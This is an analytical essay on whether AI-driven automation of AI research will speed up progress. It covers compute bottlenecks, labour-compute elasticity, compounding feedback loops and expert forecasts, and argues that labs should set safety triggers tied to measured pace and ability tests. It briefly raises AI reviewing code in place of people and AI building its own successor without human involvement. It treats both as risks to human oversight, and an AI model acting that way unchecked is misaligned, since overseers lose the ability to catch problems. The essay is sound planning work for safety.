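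The weakest data are the figures for research compute, which labs don't publish. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every lab in every year. In the near-frontier version, this keeps the number of experiments constant, so the data could not show labs trading experiments for staff even if they did. They acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed a lot.

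One argument still supports the near-frontier version. Adding the size of frontier training runs to the calculation reversed the result, but it should have made no difference if the ordinary version were right. This is more a reason to distrust the ordinary version than to believe the near-frontier one. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

The elasticity matters most for self-sustaining acceleration. In Whitfill and Wu's model, algorithms improve at a rate proportional to A^φ × F^λ. A is the quality of existing algorithms, and F is the research output from the formula above. The exponent φ is above one if proportional improvements get easier to find as algorithms improve, and below one if they get harder. The exponent λ, which is at most one, allows for the waste when many researchers work in parallel. Suppose AI can fully replace human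 researchers and compute stays fixed. Algorithms then improve explosively under these conditions:

- **Elasticity above one:** φ + λ must exceed 1.
- **Elasticity of exactly one:** φ + (1 − a)λ must exceed 1.
- **Elasticity below one:** φ must exceed 1.

The last condition is very hard to meet. If improvements got easier to find that quickly, a fixed human staff could have caused an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. An elasticity below one would therefore be good evidence against an explosion from software alone, but much weaker evidence against a two- or threefold speed-up, which is enough to ruin a safety plan.

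### Where the chips go

According to Cunningham and colleagues, Epoch AI also estimated that about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to final training runs and about 90% to experiments. Other researchers have found similar proportions at Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models.

This looks incompatible with the one-to-three ratio that Whitfill and Wu used for the same company in the same year. The sources probably define experiments differently. Epoch's definition covers any training that did not directly affect the weights of a public product, which would include a large run that OpenAI never released. A constant error in the ratio would not change Whitfill and Wu's elasticities, but a ratio that drifted over the decade would.

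More recent figures come from Anthropic's prospectus for its planned share sale. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) breaks down the company's $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026:

| Use of compute | Spending | Share of the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | $2.38 billion | 27% |
| Free access to Claude (estimate) | At most $640 million | At most 7% |
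| Training, research and internal use (estimate) | At least $5.93 billion | At least 66% |

Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use was about five times what it was a year earlier. This category combines experiments, final training runs and agents working for its own staff, so readers can't tell from the total which is growing fastest. Anthropic runs its compute as a single pool and doesn't disclose how it decides the split.

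The filing does show that chips are scarce. Anthropic told investors that customer demand exceeds its available compute, and it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. A lab that finds compute is limiting its progress therefore can't quickly buy more. It can take chips from customers, which loses revenue, or from other research, including safety research.

Labs have strong commercial reasons to put more chips into research whether labour or compute limits progress. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to achieve recursive self-improvement and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. He puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more.

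### Whether methods must prove themselves at full scale

Abundant labour could make up for a shortage of chips by running many small experiments, if those experiments reliably showed what works in large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) provides the best evidence against this.

"On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI" starts from an earlier estimate that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. It removes well-known innovations from a small model, one at a time, and measures how much more compute the model needs to perform as well. Most of the innovations cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Even with other researchers' estimates for improvements it couldn't test, the paper accounts for a gain of less than 100 times at small scale.

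Most of the missing gain seems to come from methods that help more as models grow. The main example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced the older LSTM design. The team trained both at a range of small sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of training compute, the team estimated an early transformer's advantage at about 350 times. The transformer and a 2022 correction to how labs balance model size against training data together account for 88% of the gains the team could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

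This is a problem for a lab that hopes to replace large experiments with small ones. A small test in 2017 would have understated the value of the most important innovation of the period. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some methods might even perform worse at small scale and better at large scale, so researchers would discard them after small tests.

Combining innovations can also produce a smaller gain than their separate results suggest. When the team multiplied the gains from the separate innovations, they got 21.7 times, but putting all the innovations into one model gave a gain of 7.9 times. If a thousand agents each report a 2% improvement, the combined improvement may be far smaller than the reports imply.

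The study's largest model had only 29 million parameters (the learned numbers inside a model), far fewer than frontier models have, and the 350-fold figure depends on extending a trend line far beyond the data. The study also covers no innovations after 2023, so it misses most of the recent work on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks.

The paper's method also partly answers the objection. The team found that the transformer's advantage grew with size by comparing several small models, without training a large one. A lab can test a new idea the same way, using a fraction of the compute of a full-scale run.

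It might still get the answer wrong. The 2022 correction fixed an error in an influential 2020 study, which got the balance between model size and data wrong partly because its models were too small. Gundlach and colleagues also knew in advance that the transformer had won, which made it much easier to decide what to measure.

Cunningham and colleagues instead reply that labs may have found methods that favour large scale because they were buying more compute every year and had no reason to look for others. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips might look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. This is possible, but nobody has shown how much progress such methods could bring. Their paper also describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by training compute. In that case, a sudden leap in algorithms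 would bring no progress beyond the limit until more chips arrived.

### The case that labour still matters

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports how five current or former employees of leading AI companies saw the trade-off between labour and compute in March 2024, before coding agents were widespread. Interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each member of staff and that each copy thought 30 times as fast as a person, giving 900 times the labour.

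Most of the five said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. One said that researchers already had a backlog of experiments waiting for compute. Even so, they guessed that overall progress would go between 2 and 20 times faster. With 900 times the labour and a = 0.5 in the production function, those guesses correspond to elasticities between about 0.5 and 0.9, so they expected compute to hold research back but disagreed widely about how much.

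The sample was very small, with five people from the interviewers' own professional networks, and Forethought thinks their views best represent researchers who expect fast progress. The scenario also gave the company enough extra compute to run all the copies without taking any from experiments, which real labs don't have.

#### Slow corporations

Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, approach the question from the other direction. They compare three imaginary companies with the same total compute:

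| Company | Staff | Quality of staff | Time to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 800 | Nobody above today's median | 1 week |
| NormalCorp | 4,000 | As at a frontier lab | 1 year |
| AutomatedCorp | 200,000 | All world-class | 50 years |

AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent AI researchers who think 50 times as fast as people. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's progress. They argue that if having so much less labour makes a lab at least ten times slower, having much more should make it at least ten times faster. Their best guess is that AutomatedCorp would progress about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp.

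The argument is useful against the claim that labour hardly matters. But someone who believes in a compute bottleneck can accept the guess about SlowCorp and reject the one about AutomatedCorp, because losing a necessary input reduces output far more than a surplus of it raises output. In the bottom row of the first table, ten times the labour raises output by a factor of 1.8, while a tenth of the labour cuts it by a factor of 5.5.

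Greenblatt and Lifland anticipate this argument with the example of a wheat farm, where a hundredth of the water would ruin the harvest but a hundred times the water would add little. They reply that the compute available for AI research has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since 2012 and research worked throughout, so today's balance of labour and compute is probably not special. They also imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people and could use the same argument to conclude, wrongly, that human-speed researchers would hardly help them.

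The reply about history is strong if raw compute matters most, but much weaker if methods must be tested near full scale. Frontier models grew along with research compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run may have changed by far less than seven orders of magnitude. History would then provide little evidence about what happens when labour grows but the number of such experiments doesn't.

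Training models with less compute doesn't fully solve this either. In the scenario, AutomatedCorp's algorithms let it train a model of roughly GPT-4's quality in a week on 100 chips. That would be excellent for learning about models like GPT-4, but AutomatedCorp's best models would by then be far larger. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments and frontier runs in the same proportion, so the lab can run no more frontier-sized experiments than before.

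#### Smaller and better experiments

The most direct way for labour to replace compute is to learn more from each experiment, which Whitfill and Wu include in their near-frontier version. If a team can reliably predict frontier results from experiments a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand experiments with the compute that one frontier experiment would use. This doesn't change the bottleneck as long as people and AI are equally good at such predictions, but if AI gets steadily better at them, labour does replace compute.

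Gundlach's results and the researchers' examples in the Forethought interviews are directly relevant here. One researcher pointed out that training a model on human feedback might not improve GPT-2 even though it works on GPT-4. A lab can measure how serious this problem is in its own work by writing down what the small experiments predict before each large run and comparing the prediction with the result afterwards. If the predictions improve as agents do more of the analysis, compute is becoming less of a bottleneck.

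The full-scale objection applies less to better choice of experiments, because a team that realises an experiment addresses the wrong question saves the compute whatever the size of the model. One interviewee thought that avoiding such mistakes would bring a significant gain. Another suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value, so better selection could help a lot. A sceptical interviewee replied that many people are already good at choosing experiments, and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone can get. The interviewees also expected smaller gains for large experiments, because teams usually find the bugs at small scale first.

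#### Improvements that need few chips

The objection doesn't apply to some improvements, such as fine-tuning and better scaffolding. They need little compute, as Davidson pointed out in 2023, and researchers test them directly on the finished model, so they don't have to guess how a result will carry over to a larger one. One of Forethought's interviewees said that talent limits fine-tuning more than compute does.

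Extra labour probably helps most reliably with improvements made after the main training run. How much it can help is less clear, because labs publish little about how much compute they now use for reinforcement learning and other training at that stage. If that amount has grown a lot since 2023, fewer of these improvements may still be possible with little compute.

### Where the bottlenecks have moved in practice

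The debate about labour and compute can distract from bottlenecks that labs have already run into, often at steps that people still do.

#### Code review

The code-review bottleneck that Anthropic reported in June arises because AI speeds up writing code but not reviewing it. Suppose a change used to take eight hours to write and two hours to review. If AI cuts the writing to one hour and review still takes two, the total falls from ten hours to three, and review's share of the time rises from a fifth to two-thirds.

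According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic's second-quarter figure for the typical engineer was eight times. The two figures may not be comparable, because a few engineers running many agents can pull up an average.

Lines of code are a poor measure of progress but a reasonable measure of how much there is to review. An engineer who spent four hours a week reviewing code in 2024 would need 180 hours to review 45 times as much code with the same care, and a week has only 168. People therefore can't be reading all of it as carefully as they used to.

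A lab limited by human code review can let AI do more of the reviewing, have people read only the riskiest changes, or slow down the writing of code. Letting AI review the code removes the bottleneck most completely, but it also removes the step where a person would have noticed a problem. Planners should therefore weigh the time saved against the risk of missing problems.

#### Agents and experiments competing for chips

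AI labour also uses compute. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so this share must have started at 1% or less.

While the share was tiny, agents took almost nothing from experiments. That changes as it grows. Imagine a lab with a fixed number of research chips that starts with 5% of them running agents and 95% running experiments. To keep the example simple, suppose agents do all the research labour and a is 0.5. Research output then changes as follows:

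| Share of chips running agents | Output at elasticity 1 | Output at elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 2.3 | 1.0 |

At an elasticity of 1, the lab's output is highest when half of its chips run agents. At 0.5, output is highest when about 19% do, and raising the share to half gives the lab ten times the labour it started with but no more output. A lab that tracked only its agent hours would think it was doing well in both cases.

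Agents also create demand for experiments, which made up most of the cost of the agents' runs in METR's NanoGPT tests. Those runs levelled off early, which Cunningham and colleagues take as a sign that the returns to spending more on agents currently fall quickly. Better models or better ideas from people could change that.

#### The parts of training that AI can't yet improve

AI is likely to help most where checking an answer takes little compute. Checking whether a new architecture is better takes much more compute than checking whether code runs faster. Cunningham and colleagues expect this difference to produce "growth spurts" that stall.

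If two necessary parts of a training process each use half the compute, and AI nearly eliminates the compute needed for one of them, the whole process becomes only about twice as efficient. Some parts also have natural limits. Code that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can at most double in speed. A lab that sees rapid gains from AI should therefore check which parts of training they come from before assuming in next year's plan that they will continue.

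Data can also be a bottleneck. One of Forethought's interviewees pointed to robotics, where researchers need results from the physical world, which arrive slowly no matter how many AI researchers there are.

### Asking the managers

A lab has a cheap way to learn more about its own situation. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with:

- twice the researchers and the same compute
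- twice the compute and the same researchers
- twice of both

The production function makes the answers easy to interpret once each is written as a multiple of current progress. If the multiple for doubling researchers times the multiple for doubling compute is smaller than the multiple for doubling both, the elasticity of substitution is below one, and labour and compute are complements. If the product is larger, they are substitutes, and if it is equal, the elasticity is one.

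Suppose managers expect 1.25 times the progress from doubling the researchers, 1.43 times from doubling compute, and 2 times from doubling both. Multiplying 1.25 by 1.43 gives about 1.8, which is less than 2. These answers fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 with a weight of 0.6 on compute. At those values, unlimited labour would raise progress to only about 1.7 times its current level. If the managers had said 1.5, 1.5 and 2, the product would be 2.25, and the lab should expect labour to replace compute easily.

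Small differences in the answers can greatly change the conclusion, so the lab should ask many managers and look at the spread. It should also ask about each area separately, because scaffolding teams and architecture teams probably face different limits. Managers may overstate their need for whatever they are requesting in the next budget. Staff estimates of their own AI uplift have been unreliable even for work they had just finished, so the lab should be cautious about their guesses on resources they have never had.

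Spending records offer a partial check. If a lab divides its research budget well, the share it spends on compute roughly equals compute's weight a. That share will be too low if the lab can't buy as many chips as it wants, and it doesn't measure the elasticity.

The best test is an experiment in which a lab gives similar teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, then compares what they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive, and suggest making it cheaper by varying AI labour instead of human labour. That would also be more relevant to planning, because most of the labour a lab adds over the next few years will probably come from AI. To be useful, the experiment should include some teams with far more agents than they would normally use, because at today's levels of AI help, progress would look similar whether labour or compute were the limit.

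## Turning a speed-up into a schedule with triggers

A progress multiplier measured today describes only today's pace. A two-year safety project has to cope with any change in pace before it ends, so planners also need to know whether the speed-up is likely to cause further speed-ups.

### Whether the speed-up will compound

Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models do more research, and more research produces better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of this loop by multiplying three numbers:

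- **Return to research:** how much algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises. Research effort combines human researchers, AI agents and experiment compute.
- **Response of research effort to capability:** how much more research effort a lab gets from more capable models.
- **Response of capability to algorithmic efficiency:** how much more capable models become when algorithms improve.

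If the product is greater than 1, each round of gains is larger than the last, so the acceleration sustains itself. If it is less than 1, each round is smaller than the last, so the speed-up levels off.

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the combined benchmark score. Epoch AI's data imply that tripling training compute adds about seven points to the ECI, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds the same number. This makes the response of capability about 6.5 in their units.

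These two figures determine how large the remaining one must be:

1 × (response of research effort) × 6.5 > 1, so the response must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15.

Each extra ECI point must therefore increase research effort by about 15%. At that rate, seven points would roughly triple research effort, the increase needed to triple algorithmic efficiency again. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

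To estimate the real figure, Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineering. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If researchers' output rose fourfold over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff survey suggested, it rose about 9% per point, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4.

At 9%, the product of the three numbers is about 0.56, well short of the 1 needed to sustain an acceleration. The loop still matters to a planner because it could more than double the effect of everything else the lab does. An outside boost of 1% to algorithmic efficiency leads to a further 0.56%, then 0.31%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%.

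#### How far to trust the 9%

The 9% per point is probably too high as an average. It relies on self-reports and assumes that research effort grows as much as people's output, although research also needs compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour counts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour multiplies the total by only about 1.6, or 3% per point. The calculation also mixes two models, because the survey asked about Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are counted up to Opus 4.8.

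But an average over 16 points may understate the return on the latest one. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return to be rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In Anthropic's Slack polls, self-reported productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and a newer internal model. If those models are less than about five points apart, each of the latest points raised self-reported productivity by more than 15%. The polls are too weak to establish that, but a planner should watch the return on each new model as well as the average.

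The 15% threshold is no more certain, because it depends on how fast algorithms improve, and Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5x to 10x a year. The table shows the threshold for each estimate, assuming, as they do, that research effort triples every year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
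| 1.5 times | Pretraining, at small scale | 42% |
| 2.5 times | Pretraining, at frontier scale | 18% |
| 3 times | Pretraining, the value they use | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All of training | 13% |
| 10 times | All of training | 7% |

In the bottom row the threshold falls below 9%, and by the same reasoning the acceleration would already be self-sustaining. But that estimate dates from 2026, when agents were probably making research effort grow faster than threefold. If effort had also grown tenfold, the threshold would be back at 15%. Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

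A lab can check the result against its own spending. Cunningham and colleagues suggest treating one ECI point as equivalent to running roughly 15% to 30% more agents. More agents add to research effort in proportion to agents' share of research spending, so one point could bring 15% more research effort only if running agents took up half of that spending at the high end of the range, or all of it at the low end. The 15% to 30% estimate comes from research published in 2023 and needs updating, but labs, unlike outsiders, know what they spend on agents.

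### How an acceleration could fizzle out

The loop could also strengthen past the threshold and then weaken if agents run short of compute for experiments, run out of easy improvements, or speed up only one part of training.

Data is another possible limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress is progress in data. They think that better filtering of pretraining text brings a one-off gain, but that labs may find it easier to keep producing data for later training with AI's help. Toner and colleagues offer some evidence for this. They heard from an employee of a frontier lab who was using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand new training environments, far more than he could have made himself.

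An acceleration might also be narrow. AI could improve rapidly at work whose results are easy to check, such as optimising algorithms, and more slowly at messier work. That would limit the economic effects, but not necessarily the risks. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. Their examples of easily checked work include coding in general, and finding a way to break into a computer system is largely a coding problem whose solution either works or doesn't. Dangerous cyber capabilities could therefore arrive early while other dangerous capabilities stay on the old schedule, so a lab may need a separate estimate of the pace for each danger.

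Opposition outside the labs could slow the growth of compute. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Revenue speeds up that growth, because more capable models earn more money, which pays for more chips and data. The calibration leaves out this feedback, partly because it takes effect more slowly than better algorithms do.

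METR's researchers don't find the evidence for any of the limits overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What forecasters expect

The most carefully defined forecast comes from METR (2025), which worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions). METR and the institute asked them whether progress would triple in speed before 2029. They defined tripling as effective compute, which combines training compute with better algorithms, growing by as large a factor in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

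The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups thought improvements made after the main training run were most likely to speed up, and that a large acceleration in physical compute was unlikely.

The superforecasters and experts also said what evidence would change their minds. If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median would rise to 18%, while the experts' would barely change, at 20.5%. If AI beat people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take about a day, their forecasts would change little, because many already expected this to happen by 2027. Month-long projects are therefore the more useful milestone to track.

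METR calls the results only suggestive. The sample was tiny, and participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on some questions. They answered in 2025, before AI agents were doing most of the coding at frontier labs.

In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) forecast a different event, the arrival of an AI system that could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement. He put the chance at 60% or more by the end of 2028 and did not expect it in 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* gives his figure for 2027 as 30%.

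Clark argues that most AI progress comes from engineering work, in which people make a system larger, find out what breaks and fix it, so AI could automate its own development without having radical new ideas. He points to CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce a paper's results from its code. The best score on its hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025.

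Clark's evidence is weaker for the parts of research that require judgement. Reproducing a result from working code is much easier than deciding which result is worth pursuing. On PostTrainBench, where agents fine-tune small open models, the best systems scored 25% to 28%, against 51% for the versions that professional researchers made. Clark doesn't think AI can yet invent radical new ideas. He expects a model to train its successor from start to finish within a year or two, but perhaps not at the frontier, where training costs far more. A small-scale demonstration would give planners an early warning.

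OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which according to Fortune (2026) would set its own research questions. A target is weaker evidence about timing than a forecast, because companies choose targets partly to motivate their staff. OpenAI did meet its previous target, a research intern, on time, although it judged this by its own measurements.

These forecasts can't be averaged because they predict different events. An AI might be able to build its successor without tripling the pace of progress, if limited compute slowed it down, and the pace might triple while people still chose every project. But a planner doesn't need to choose between the forecasts, because a 20% chance of threefold progress before 2029 is too high to leave out of a two-year plan.

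### Converting calendar time into progress

Suppose a safety project would normally take 12 months. Half of that is research and coding, which AI makes three times faster. The other half is spent waiting for hardware, training staff and arranging outside reviews, which AI doesn't speed up. The project now takes 2 + 6 = 8 months, so its overall speed-up is 1.5.

If capabilities are advancing at three times their ordinary pace, those eight months bring 24 months of ordinary progress. The project finishes four months early, but the models it has to protect against are more advanced than planned by a year of ordinary progress.

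| Speed-up of the safety project | Speed-up of capabilities | Calendar time | Ordinary progress in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 12 months | 12 months |
| None | 3 times | 12 months | 36 months |
| 1.5 times | 3 times | 8 months | 24 months |
| 3 times | 3 times | 4 months | 12 months |

The last column follows from a simple formula:

ordinary progress during the project = normal length × (speed-up of capabilities ÷ speed-up of safety work).

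A safety team can become more productive and still fall behind, because only its speed-up relative to capabilities research matters. If both speed up equally, the team has to handle the same models as before, but everyone has less calendar time to notice and correct mistakes.

The calculation is harder if the feedback loop is strengthening, because the pace rises during the project. Suppose the lab measures a pace of 2 at the start of the eight-month project and so expects 16 months' worth of progress. If the pace rises steadily to 4 by the end, it averages 3, and the lab again has to cope with 24 months' worth.

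### Why plans should hang on triggers

Even the current pace is uncertain. METR's figure for Anthropic's speed-up could plausibly be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Eight months could therefore bring anywhere from about 10 to 24 months of ordinary progress, and no single start date would suit both ends of that range.

A trigger is a measured condition, set in advance, at which the lab must take a stated action. For example, a lab might plan to begin a security project when models come within a certain distance of the dangerous level, rather than on a fixed date such as next January. The project then starts sooner if progress speeds up, and the lab keeps its staff on other work if progress stalls.

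The distance has to cover the time the lab takes to notice and decide, as well as the project itself:

distance = speed-up of capabilities × (delay + normal length ÷ speed-up of safety work).

Suppose the lab measures progress every two months and then needs a month to decide, so the delay can be up to three months. For the 12-month project in the example, the distance is 3 × (3 + 8), or 33 months of ordinary progress. If the lab believes the dangerous level is 40 months of ordinary progress away, it has seven months of ordinary progress to spare, which will take a little over two months at the current pace. If the level is only 30 months away, the lab has missed the trigger and should start at once.

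For a short project, most of the distance comes from the delay. A fix that normally takes one month needs a distance of about 11 months, nine of which pass before anyone starts work. Measuring more often helps short projects a lot, but makes little difference to a project that needs a new data centre.

To set a trigger, the lab has to estimate where the dangerous level is and how far below it the trigger should be. That distance depends on the same uncertain pace that made dates unreliable, but the lab can recalculate it after each measurement. It can also allow for error by using the high end of its range for the pace. That will cause some false alarms, which do little harm if the trigger only starts a project that the lab would have needed eventually.

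Managers may also be tempted to dispute a trigger when it becomes inconvenient. This is harder if, before knowing the result, the lab has written down what it will measure, what level sets off the trigger and who decides.

### Two proposed alarm levels

The pace of progress can be a trigger. In Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), Davidson proposed treating AI that could triple the pace of software progress as dangerous. Software progress means gains from algorithms, prompts, scaffolding and fine-tuning, not extra chips. At triple the pace, a lab that had been halving the compute needed to train a given model every 12 months would halve it every four months, and after a year would need only an eighth as much.

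He chose a factor of three because he thought a speed-up that large would require AI that could automate more than three-quarters of AI R&D, and that further acceleration might follow soon afterwards. These are rough judgements in a research note, and he doesn't derive them from a model.

Davidson's warning level is a doubling of the 2020–23 pace of software progress. A lab reaches it by making three years' worth of progress in 18 months or less, if AI is plausibly the cause. The long period guards against a lucky run of discoveries. If AI is very likely the cause, a year's worth of progress in six months is enough. Davidson wants labs to measure their pace every two months, and to pause at the warning level unless strong protections are in place.

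The speed-up could jump from below 2x to above 3x before a lab's measurements detected the change. Davidson therefore adds a test of what AI can do by itself. A lab might give a model ten AI R&D tasks, and argue that a model unable to complete five of them could not greatly accelerate progress. The test only has to be easy enough that any model capable of tripling the pace of progress would pass it, so it doesn't have to estimate the speed-up.

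Such a test will give false alarms, because a model may pass it and still make little difference in practice. Davidson suggests the lab could then give the model to a few employees and measure its effect on their work with a randomised trial and a survey. If the lab decides to continue, it should review that decision every month for six months and set a new, harder test.

### The threshold at Anthropic

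Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, contains a similar pair of tests. The company considers its AI R&D threshold met in either of these cases:

- **Substitution:** its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
- **Acceleration:** it observes or expects twice the ordinary rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

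The ordinary rate here is the higher of the rate that Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI.

An earlier version of the policy did not specify whether the doubling referred to capabilities or to researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it referred to capabilities. The difference is large, since its staff had already reported a fourfold gain in their own output.

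#### How twofold compares with threefold

Anthropic's twofold criterion covers all progress, including progress from extra compute, while Davidson's threefold danger level covers only software progress. The lower number therefore does not necessarily make Anthropic's criterion stricter.

The policy illustrates the doubling with a lab whose training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year. Together these give a ninefold gain, so doubling the pace means an 81-fold gain (nine times nine) in a year. If compute still triples, algorithmic efficiency has to improve 27-fold, which is three years of progress at the usual rate.

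| Level | Yearly software gain | Yearly gain from software and compute | Pace of software progress | Pace of all progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 times | 9 times | 1 | 1 |
| Davidson's warning | 9 times | 27 times | 2 | 1.5 |
| Davidson's danger level | 27 times | 81 times | 3 | 2 |
| Anthropic's criterion | 27 times | 81 times | 3 | 2 |

On these figures, Anthropic's threshold comes at the point Davidson calls dangerous, and his warning would come well before it. If compute normally grows faster than algorithms improve, the threshold comes later still. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth in training compute of four to five times a year. At that rate, with algorithmic efficiency tripling each year, software progress would have to run at 3.3 to 3.5 times its normal pace to double the overall pace.

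Anthropic's policy says that earlier thresholds with lighter requirements may be sensible. A lab planning safety work probably needs an earlier threshold, because a project that starts only after the overall pace has doubled will run when progress is fastest.

#### What Anthropic has found

In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D threshold then in force. But it acknowledged that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already committed to publishing a sabotage risk report for each clearly stronger model, so that less would depend on the threshold decision. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with releasing the model but thought the process behind the decision was breaking down and might not lead to the right decision for Opus 5.

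Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Opus 5 in July. It found that the model was comparable to Mythos 5 at AI R&D and not close to substituting for the company's researchers. It also found no acceleration large enough to cross the threshold. In August, Anthropic still estimated that AI was making its research less than twice as fast.

METR's October estimate of a roughly doubled pace, due mostly to AI, makes it harder to say that Anthropic is still below the threshold. That depends largely on the baseline. METR's comparison period may have been unusually slow, whereas Anthropic's criterion uses the fastest extended period without much help from AI, which could give a lower ratio. The policy also requires a judgement that the acceleration is likely to continue. The estimate is uncertain and close to 2, so reasonable people could disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

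This is a good reason to fix the baseline in advance. A lab that chooses its comparison period after seeing the results can usually find one that puts it on whichever side of the trigger threshold it prefers.

#### Milestones based on ability

OpenAI's "research intern" and "automated researcher" milestones resemble Anthropic's substitution test because they describe what a system can do. Unlike a measurement of acceleration, a test of ability can give warning before the pace of research changes. But it is a poor guide to how much faster progress will become. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to grow more slowly than its measures of agent use, because research has many other bottlenecks.

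A lab therefore needs triggers based on both ability tests and the measured pace of research. It can use ability tests to decide when to start slow work, such as security projects, before it knows whether the pace will rise. It can then measure the pace to decide whether to move the remaining dates.

### Detecting the change in time

Davidson's warning sign, three years' worth of progress in 18 months, would detect a sudden jump late. If the pace of software progress tripled overnight, the condition would be met only after nine months. By then the lab would have made 27 months' worth of progress since the jump, which makes three years when added to the nine months of ordinary progress before it. His shorter version, a year's worth of progress in six months, would be met after three months but is easier to set off by chance. Measuring every two months can add up to two months to either delay.

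Anthropic's wording lets the company act on an acceleration it expects as well as one it observes. This helps only if someone is responsible for forecasting the pace and the company is willing to act before the evidence is complete.

#### Tests that models outgrow

A test also stops working as a trigger once most models pass it, because it can't show which of them are dangerous. CORE-Bench lasted only 15 months before a model scored nearly full marks. If progress were three times as fast, a test like that would last five months.

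METR's time horizons show how quickly the tasks have to grow. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Clark reports that the horizon rose from about 40 minutes in 2024 to about 12 hours in early 2026, and that Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, thought 100 hours by the end of 2026 was not unreasonable.

Measuring a horizon of 100 hours requires tasks that take people at least two and a half working weeks. Someone has to design these tasks, and skilled people have to attempt them to establish how long they take. AI can help with the design, but it can't shorten the human attempts without spoiling the comparison. The lab should therefore build the next set of tasks while the current set still separates strong models from weak ones.

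#### Less time between models

Testing each model well also takes time. Testers have to find the prompts and tools that bring out its best performance, or they will underestimate what it can do. Anthropic originally had to run its tests every three months. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. One round had finished three days late, and the extra days had improved the results.

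That was a reasonable response at an ordinary pace. At three times that pace, 18 months' worth of progress happens in the six months between tests. Model releases have also come less than six months apart. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Mythos Preview in April.

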